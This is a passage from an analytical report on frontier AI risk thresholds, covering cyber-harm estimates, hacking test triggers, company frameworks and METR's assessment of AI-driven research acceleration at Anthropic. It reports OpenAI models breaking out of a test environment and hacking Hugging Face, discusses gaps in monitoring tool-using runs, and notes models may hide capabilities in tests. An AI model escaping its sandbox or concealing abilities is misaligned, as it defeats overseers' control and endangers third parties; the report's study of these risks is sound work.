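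The 60 per cent figure is also an unreliable estimate of success against real companies. The paper multiplies the chances of success at each stage of such an attack and gets 8.4 per cent, but does not resolve the discrepancy. With the lower figure, attacks on larger companies would add $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

The choice of baseline matters even more, because every result is proportional to it. In 2024 the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from online crime. Anterola and colleagues reasonably treat this as a lower bound, since it covers only what people reported to one agency. A modeller who started from it would conclude that AI adds about $2.3 billion a year in losses.

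### How much access a company could allow

Anterola and colleagues set the acceptable level of harm at $1 billion, the amount of damage that California and New York laws use in their definitions of catastrophic risk. If public access adds $67.9 billion of harm, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access. The figure is about 7 per cent with the lowest baseline in the range and 0.7 per cent with the highest. The next table shows the harm they calculate for different forms of access.

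| Who can use the model | Assumed exposure, compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with a copy of the model to modify | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| The public | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 45–60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.1–9% | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | about 0% | under $0.01 billion |

On these numbers, safety filters are far from sufficient, but vetting is enough. The conclusion about vetting is fragile. It assumes that exposure for vetted customers ranges from 0.1 per cent for the least skilled attackers to 9 per cent for state-backed ones, and nobody has measured any of these figures. If exposure were a little over three times as high as assumed, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. The finding about public access is more robust, since it holds for every baseline between $100 billion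 and $1 trillion.

California's $1 billion figure is a poor match for what they calculated, as they acknowledge, because it refers to a single incident, whereas theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. For example, about 1.9 million password thefts at $10,000 each come to $19 billion, but none is a catastrophe. A government may also want to limit the yearly total, but it would need to justify that limit separately. It would also struggle to check compliance, because an extra $1 billion is 0.2 per cent of the baseline, and the range of uncertainty around that baseline is $900 billion wide.

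### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

The harm model adds up the harm from the ten kinds of attack as if they were unrelated, although a stolen password can lead to a ransomware attack. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using a *Bayesian network* instead, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which the probability of each depends on those linked to it. When there is new evidence about one quantity, a computer recalculates the probabilities of the others.

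Suppose experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model gives attackers serious help. The model then passes a hacking test. Models that give such help pass it 90 per cent of the time, and other models pass it 30 per cent of the time. The probability rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or 43 per cent. A few months later, insurers report more claims than usual. If this happens 60 per cent of the time when a model helps attackers and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't, the probability rises again, to 69 per cent. A company that had set its limit at 50 per cent would now have to act, although neither piece of evidence was conclusive.

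A network can also represent overlapping evidence. If two laboratories use the same exercises, a pass at the second adds little evidence to a pass at the first, and the modeller can include that link. Jackson and colleagues break the risk from deceptive messages into parts such as the quality of the messages, their number and the countermeasures against them.

They don't propose a particular threshold, and their method needs the same missing data as the harm model. Experts have to supply the 90 and 30 per cent in the example, and if they all share a mistaken belief, as the cod scientists may have done, the network's estimate will reflect it. The method's main advantage is that people can revise one link when they learn something new, without rebuilding the whole estimate.

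### A trigger that one success sets off

Anterola and colleagues propose using a test on a simulated company network, rather than the $1 billion, to decide when a company must add safeguards. A full attack in the test takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026, but neither finished. In April, GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Under the proposal, a company has to strengthen its safeguards once a model's true completion rate is above zero. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero to a figure such as 5 per cent because any such figure would need defending, whereas the first completions marked a visible change in what models could do.

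Their harm model doesn't support this choice of threshold. By its estimate, public access to an AI model that never finishes the exercise would still add $49.9 billion in harm a year, because most of the modelled harm comes from crimes that don't require the ability to finish it. That is about 50 times their $1 billion benchmark. With GPT-5.5's completion rate, the figure is $55.9 billion. A threshold calculated from $1 billion would therefore have to lie well below the first completion. They say the trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed, which means they didn't derive it from an acceptable level of harm.

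To prevent a single lucky attempt from setting off the trigger, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. They use the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method. At the usual 95 per cent level, the lower bound is the true rate at which a result at least this good would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. For one success in ten, it is the p that solves

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025

which gives p = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent. The upper bound is the true rate at which a result this bad or worse would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. For no successes in ten, it solves (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives 31 per cent.

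| Successes in 10 attempts | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 45% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 56% |
| 6 | 26% | 88% |

The lower bound is above zero after any success, so the statistical condition is equivalent to requiring at least one success. One lucky attempt can still determine whether a company has to add safeguards. Suppose two companies have equally able models, each with a true completion rate of 5 per cent. Each model has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so one company could easily have to add safeguards while the other doesn't.

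Strictly speaking, the rule never gives a false alarm, because a model with a true success rate of zero can't succeed even once. But a rate of one in a million is also above zero, and hardly anybody would demand safeguards at that rate. The more attempts a company makes, the lower the success rate that can trigger the rule. With 100 attempts, even a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time will probably trigger it. Anterola and colleagues say that testers must fix the number of attempts in advance, but the rule doesn't specify a number.

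The failures are more worrying, because a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true rate of taking over the simulated network of nearly 31 per cent. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Opus 4.6 as below 5 per cent after ten failures, which are far too few to support that figure.

A rule could instead require a company to add safeguards unless the *upper* bound is below some agreed rate. This would be a numerical form of the "cannot rule out" rule. To get the upper bound below 5 per cent, a model would have to fail 72 times in a row. If an attempt uses 100 million tokens and a million tokens cost $5, the 72 attempts would cost $36,000, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. The agreed rate would need a justification, as a rate of zero also does.

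### Why the test needs a fixed computing budget

A model gets further in the exercise if testers let it produce more tokens. In the experiments that Anterola and colleagues draw on, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of a plateau. If the rule didn't fix the budget, a company could keep its model below the trigger by stopping each attempt early, and different companies' results would not be comparable. GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps in 2024, but its testers gave it a tenth of the budget later models got, so the improvement since then looks larger than it was.

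The proposed budget is 100 million tokens, with the same supporting software for every model. This makes the results comparable, but attackers don't have to stay within it. At $5 per million tokens, using the full budget costs $500. If the price falls to 50 cents, an attacker can buy a billion tokens for the same money, and a model that failed every attempt in testing may succeed. Testers would have to report results at several budgets or raise the budget as prices fall.

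The leading models passed this trigger months before the proposal appeared. Anterola and colleagues expect the debate to move to two higher levels. A model reaches the first when it finds unknown software flaws by itself, and the second when it breaks into well-defended networks from start to finish. They suggest measuring the first with a collection of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, but don't say what score would be too high. The best system had solved about 20 per cent of the tasks.

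### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI describes its cyber thresholds in words. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale operations by automating either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of relevant weaknesses. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

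The definitions don't say how many systems are "many" or which test decides the question. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It adds that AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work, and it isn't clear that a model that did this would count as High.

OpenAI became more cautious as its models' scores rose. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent three months later. By December the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in April 2026 and opened a programme that gave vetted users wider access.

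On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI based this conclusion on preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, continued other work on the model, and began to monitor all uses of it that involved tools.

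Further tests led to a firmer judgement, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model. Exame's *OpenAI limita modelo 'poderoso' após IA atingir nível crítico de risco cibernético* (2026) reported that Astra had found two previously unknown flaws during testing and used them together. OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

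The company also said that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests in tests designed to trick it into complying, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it is hard to relate to the 1.5 per cent exposure target. If each request has an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tries ten times has a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, which should reduce this chance, though the refusal rate doesn't show by how much.

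### An attack without a human attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither Astra nor any criminal was involved. The incident exposed a gap in the expected-harm model, because Anterola and colleagues count only attacks in which a person uses AI. They estimate that internal use causes less than $10 million of harm a year, and attribute that harm to misuse by insiders, break-ins and stolen models. The incident may well have cost less than that, so it doesn't refute their estimate. But the model has no row for an AI system that attacks somebody during a test, and better data on the ten existing rows would not have revealed the omission.

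OpenAI's safeguards had a similar weakness. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on their main training runs, and had not monitored every test or training run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. The new monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the work it monitors.

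In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI used the milder word "evolve" and said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework and covered training as well as deployment.

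By November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and thinks frontier models should have no live internet access during training. It was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model met the company's standards.

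These reviews assess whether all the protections together are sufficient for what a model can do and what it has access to. After the Hugging Face incident, that is a better question than whether a model has reached a particular level, but it leaves more to the reviewers' judgement. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November, so outsiders could not yet tell whether the definition of the Critical level would change.

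### Google DeepMind's wording and Anthropic's missing threshold

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 comes closest to a threshold based on harm. It applies the phrase from the company's biological threshold, "additional expected harm at severe scale", to high-impact cyberattacks, but doesn't define "severe" with a figure. According to the harm model, public access to today's best AI models would be far above a threshold of $1 billion a year in total, but the harm model can't be used to test a threshold of $1 billion in a single attack. An AI system could also count as High for OpenAI because it automates attacks, yet stay below Google DeepMind's threshold because good defences prevent most of the damage.

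Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its main policy. In an earlier version, it listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but said that neither the threshold nor the safeguards were clear yet. Anthropic dropped the category in the February 2026 version without settling either point, as Anterola and colleagues note. Two months later, Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network. Anthropic's policy required no safeguards for Mythos Preview, although OpenAI's framework required them for GPT-5.5. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber abilities and can choose to restrict them. According to Jackson and colleagues, it also described tiers of cyber risk in a separate compliance document but did not explicitly link them to thresholds.

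Anthropic had good reason not to set a threshold that it could not define. But California penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for lacking a threshold that their competitors have. Under such a law, a company reduces its legal risk by removing a vague promise.

### Criticism of the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, the first of the three steps Koessler and her colleagues recommend. Most scored close to zero on finding dangers that nobody had yet listed. Stelling and colleagues also found that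 some companies had weakened commitments between versions of their frameworks without a clear justification.

The scores reflect companies' written commitments, not whether they keep them, so a score of 18 per cent doesn't mean that a company controls 18 per cent of the risk. The criteria follow an earlier proposal that one of the scorers helped to write, so the scores also partly measure how closely companies agree with that proposal. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their most useful result is probably that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. Companies can't easily dismiss those practices as unrealistic, because at least one competitor has already committed to each.

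Collman, Rogero and Brewer go further in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series whose essays are published as their writers' own views. They object that developers list the dangers they can foresee and test for those, but don't estimate the risk that remains. In their view, a framework should estimate how likely the company is to overlook a dangerous ability, to miss it in testing, or to find that its safeguards don't work. If a model has five dangerous abilities and the tests have an independent 90 per cent chance of detecting each, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one goes unnoticed.

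They add that a test shows the least a model can do, because the model may hide what it can do and users may later get more out of the model. Chance alone can also make a test understate a model's ability, since the ten failed attempts are compatible with a 31 per cent success rate.

Collman and colleagues reviewed documents published between December 2023 and March 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the version they criticised. Their main complaint still applies to the cyber thresholds, because none of them includes an acceptable probability of harm. They also believe that developing artificial superintelligence with our present understanding would most likely end in disaster, so a careful estimate from a developer might not reassure them. The estimate could still be useful to people who don't share that belief.

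They want companies to publish numbers even when the numbers are guesses, whereas Koessler and colleagues warn that companies would distort the numbers if a release depended on them. A company could address both concerns by publishing its estimates with all their inputs while still basing its decisions mainly on capability thresholds. Because Anterola and colleagues published their priors, any reader can work out that their conclusion about vetted customers no longer holds if one set of guesses is off by a factor of three.

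Developers answer that the frameworks were meant for planning. OpenAI describes its own as a guide for recognising progress in what models can do and deciding in advance how to respond. It says the framework had already served this purpose when models approached the High level in biology in 2025. In November OpenAI added that its new requirements slow releases but give it more confidence to go ahead. The Astra case partly supports this reply, since the company paused work and restricted a product when a model approached a previously theoretical level.

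The reply is weaker when outsiders have to rely on the frameworks. California's law depends on them, and the European Union accepts them as part of the evidence that a company complies with the AI Act. A company can plan with words such as "severe" and "many" because its own staff decide what they mean, but a regulator checking whether the company has broken its promise needs a definition that both sides would apply the same way.

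## AI research: a threshold on how much AI speeds up its own development

The thresholds for biology and cyberattacks concern what somebody could do with a finished model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI's effect on their own research, in which staff use models to write code, run experiments and try out ideas. If this produces better models sooner, and those models speed up the research again, the companies may build models with dangerous abilities before anyone has tested for them. The extreme case is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human help.

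Faster AI progress is dangerous because it leaves people less time to prepare. Suppose a company's tests detect a dangerous ability 12 months before models can do real damage with it, and the company needs 9 months to build safeguards. If progress doubles in speed, the warning shrinks to 6 months and the safeguards come 3 months late. Any speed-up above 12 ÷ 9, or about 1.33, would make them late. But if AI also halves the time it takes to build safeguards, they are ready after 4.5 months, which is 1.5 months early. The thresholds measure only how fast capabilities improve, so they can't show whether safety work is keeping up.

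### From self-copying to doubled progress

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic looked for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. A model that succeeded half the time on a set of relevant tasks would need stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this test into a checkpoint that would only prompt more tests, and set a new threshold for AI research. A model would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or by dramatically accelerating progress.

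Anthropic measured that progress in *effective compute*, which counts better methods as if they were extra training compute. It estimated that the effective compute of the world's leading model had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Two years of growth in a single year would therefore be an increase of 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. In March 2025 it made the junior researcher criterion and the acceleration criterion separate thresholds.

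The junior researcher was an awkward benchmark. A model can write code faster than any junior researcher without being able to do everything one does, so research could speed up a great deal before a model "fully" automated the job.

Version 3 of the policy took effect in February 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article, describes the current wording, which gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that Anthropic achieves in a single year what would have taken two at its baseline pace. For the second, several conditions have to hold:

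- Anthropic observes the doubling, or expects it.
- The pace is double both the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI and the progress it would expect without such help.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

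The only number in the definition, a factor of 2, is qualified by "expect", "plausible" and "substantial", which all leave room for judgement. It is also a round number, and in the example of the late safeguards, the company was already in trouble at a factor of 1.33.

### The other companies' versions

| Threshold | What it describes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A model automates an entry-level researcher's job, or two years of growth in effective compute happen in one | Average of 2018–2024 |
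| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model could replace all research staff, or two years of progress happen in one | Fastest period without much help from AI, and the expected pace without it |
| OpenAI High | Every researcher in effect gets a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 |
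| Google DeepMind acceleration level 1 | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI | An unspecified past period |
| Google DeepMind automation level 1 | AI fully automates the work of any team improving AI, at similar cost | Human teams |

OpenAI's Critical level is much higher than Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI gives the example of producing a model generation in 4 weeks, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024. At twice the 2024 pace, it would still take 10 weeks. OpenAI calls the superhuman scientist in its definition a leading indicator and the faster model generation a lagging one.

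Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. That could be about the same as Anthropic's doubling. If half of all progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute, tripling the algorithmic half alone doubles the overall pace, since (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.

Anterola and colleagues also proposed a shared floor based on the rate of progress. A shared speedup factor would treat companies unequally. Suppose one company speeds up from 10 to 20 points a year on some index and another from 18 to 20. Only the first has doubled its pace, but both are now approaching dangerous abilities at the same speed. A shared floor in points per year would avoid this if the companies used the same index.

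### What a faster researcher does for overall progress

Anthropic cautions in its policy that doubling progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much the two may differ. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which tests AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity.

She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and better methods. AI research assistants speed up improvements in methods but not the growth of compute, so methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace requires nine times the labour. If AI only doubled what each researcher got done, methods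 would improve √2 = 1.41 times as fast. If methods and compute contributed equally, overall progress would then be (1.41 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.21 times as fast.

Cotra thinks the labour speed-up at Anthropic must now be even higher, perhaps tenfold, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and then need more and more help to keep progress at its new pace. She calls the figure very uncertain, and it depends on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally.

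Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based his estimate on code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Doubling output would in any case fall far short of Anthropic's threshold, since it gives only 1.21 in the calculation above.

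### The February report and its survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of its own staff. METR reviewed the argument and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, even though AI could greatly accelerate research long before that.

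METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Using later evidence is a fair way to judge the model, but it doesn't make the report any better. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, such as internal tests and Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

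People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a 2025 METR experiment in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. Afterwards the programmers believed that the tools had cut their time by 20 per cent, but the tools had made the tasks take 19 per cent longer. If a job would have taken 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 with it and they thought it had taken 80, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

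The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's models. The error in self-assessment may well persist, and people's estimates also depend on what they are asked. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI tools had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Correcting for an overestimate like the one in the experiment would reduce 12 to about 8, which is still a lot. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little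 effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. The poll figure is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but both are too rough for the match to mean much.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, assessed the models it had on 15 July. According to Zinner, the company wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that progress had first sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, but thought its models had been key to keeping the pace high.

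METR also saw the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By METR's calculation, the private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is below 2, but a reader of the public report couldn't tell whether the speed-up was closer to 1.97 or 1.1. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

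Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. Anthropic has used a "cannot rule out" rule for biological weapons, and under that rule 1.97 would have been more than enough to act on, but the company did not apply it here.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published that review together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staffing data and forecasts for future models, and held about 15 interviews, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

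METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the speed-up was about 2 times on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The second range is wider because it allows for doubts about the index as well as noise in the scores.

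Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had also been rising, from at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September to 1.7 in its later report on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included three recent, unreleased internal models.

The interval is too wide to show whether the true value is above or below 2. Treated as a probability distribution, it gives very roughly a 40 per cent chance that the value is above 2. The outcome also depends on three choices that more data alone wouldn't settle.

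### Which past counts as normal

Progress had already sped up once before AI did much of the research. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch AI's index, on which Anthropic modelled its own, began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when developers were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

Suppose an index rose by 8 points a year for two years, then by 15 a year for 18 months, and now rises by 28 a year. The speed-up depends on which earlier period serves as the baseline.

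| Baseline | Points per year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 8 | 3.5 |
| Whole period before the latest change | 11 | 2.5 |
| Last 18 months of that period | 15 | 1.9 |

The first two rows are above Anthropic's threshold and the third is below it. Anthropic had a good reason to choose the fastest extended period, the strictest of the three, because otherwise the jump in 2024 would count towards a threshold meant to detect automated research. The 2024 version of the policy, which used the average from 2018 to 2024, had this weakness.

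The measured speed-up also depends on when the new pace is assumed to begin. When Anthropic analysed its index in April 2026, it found a speed-up of 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second figure is based on a couple of months of data and probably reflects one unusually good model more than a lasting trend.

METR also warned that Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster than it was. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Rodriguez notes that the speed-up looks smaller when you compare Anthropic with its competitors instead of its own past. The company may partly have been catching up. METR's other explanation is that competitors had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

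### Whether an index has a speed

No single benchmark covers several years, because old models fail the hard tests and new ones get almost everything right on the easy tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind Epoch's index, which puts many benchmarks on a common scale. In essence, it assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. With α at 0.1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one that is 10 points better scores 73 per cent. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the published scores.

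The size of a point is arbitrary, but it does not affect a ratio such as 1.9. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving α would leave the predicted scores and the speed-up unchanged. The shape of the scale is a bigger problem. Suppose that the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles with every 5 points on the index. If the index rises by a steady 15 points a year, models go from 1-hour tasks to 8-hour tasks in the first year and to 64-hour tasks in the second. Progress measured in hours is eight times as fast in the second year (56 hours against 7), although the index shows no acceleration.

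Analysts prefer index points because scores rose in a fairly straight line for long stretches, which provides a natural baseline. But equal steps on the index don't necessarily bring equal increases in danger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* concedes that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do, but uses one for simplicity.

Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth. The best fit for those three measures was a one-off jump combined with a faster trend for reasoning models, but several other curves fitted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

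The philosopher Toby Ord raised the same problem about METR's result. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that without this gain the speed-up is only about 1.4. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and rose by 28.5 in the latest year, the speed-up is 1.9. Subtracting a one-off gain of 7.5 points leaves a rise of 21, which is 1.4 times the old pace.

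If Anthropic goes on to make such a jump every year, this one belongs in the trend and should not be removed. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had let it publish, and not the main part. METR had also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and without certain models or benchmarks, and nearly every version gave a figure of around 2.

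All these figures are for tasks that a computer can grade. METR cautions that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. But METR's list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, also includes evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

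### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people "can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. More staff, new data or a breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI, since progress picked up around when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own.

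Nobody can observe what would have happened at Anthropic without Claude, just as nobody can observe what would have happened without the sulphur treaty. The public report also leaves out most of METR's reasoning for the 80 per cent figure.

Even if the 80 per cent is right, it can mean two things. If we add the causes, AI contributed 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, or 0.72, so AI alone would have produced a speed-up of 1.72 rather than 1.9. If we multiply them, AI makes progress *a* times as fast and everything else makes it *b* times as fast, so a × b = 1.9. An 80 per cent share then gives a = 1.9^0.8 = 1.67 and b = 1.9^0.2 = 1.14.

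| Total speed-up | AI's part if causes add | AI's part if causes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 2.28 |

Anthropic's comparison with past progress requires a total speed-up of 2 and a "substantial" contribution from AI, and 80 per cent is surely substantial. If the threshold instead required AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 when the causes add, or 2.38 when they multiply. A measured speed-up of 2.1 would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not the stricter one.

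The policy's other baseline, the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, gives a different result. If the remaining causes alone had raised the pace to 1.18 times the old one, the current pace of 1.9 times the old one is only 1.61 times what the company would have managed without AI. Anthropic could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing a worked example with its threshold.

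### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose the removals and whether they affected the findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret the material in any case.

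Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risk worse. That is a real risk of openness in this field, but withholding the details also protects the company's business. Mowshowitz was glad the study had happened at all but wanted fewer redactions, and he supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version.

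According to KSL, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. The result has had at least one partial outside check. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested it against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced, Rodriguez reports.

The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, said he had been seriously wrong. Cotra concluded from the public report, without having seen the redacted evidence, that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

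### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it announced its own conclusion in documents for investors. Zinner compared the versions. In the first, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

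One day earlier, the company had written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the whole company. But an outsider who read only the report on the model would have got the wrong idea of that direction.

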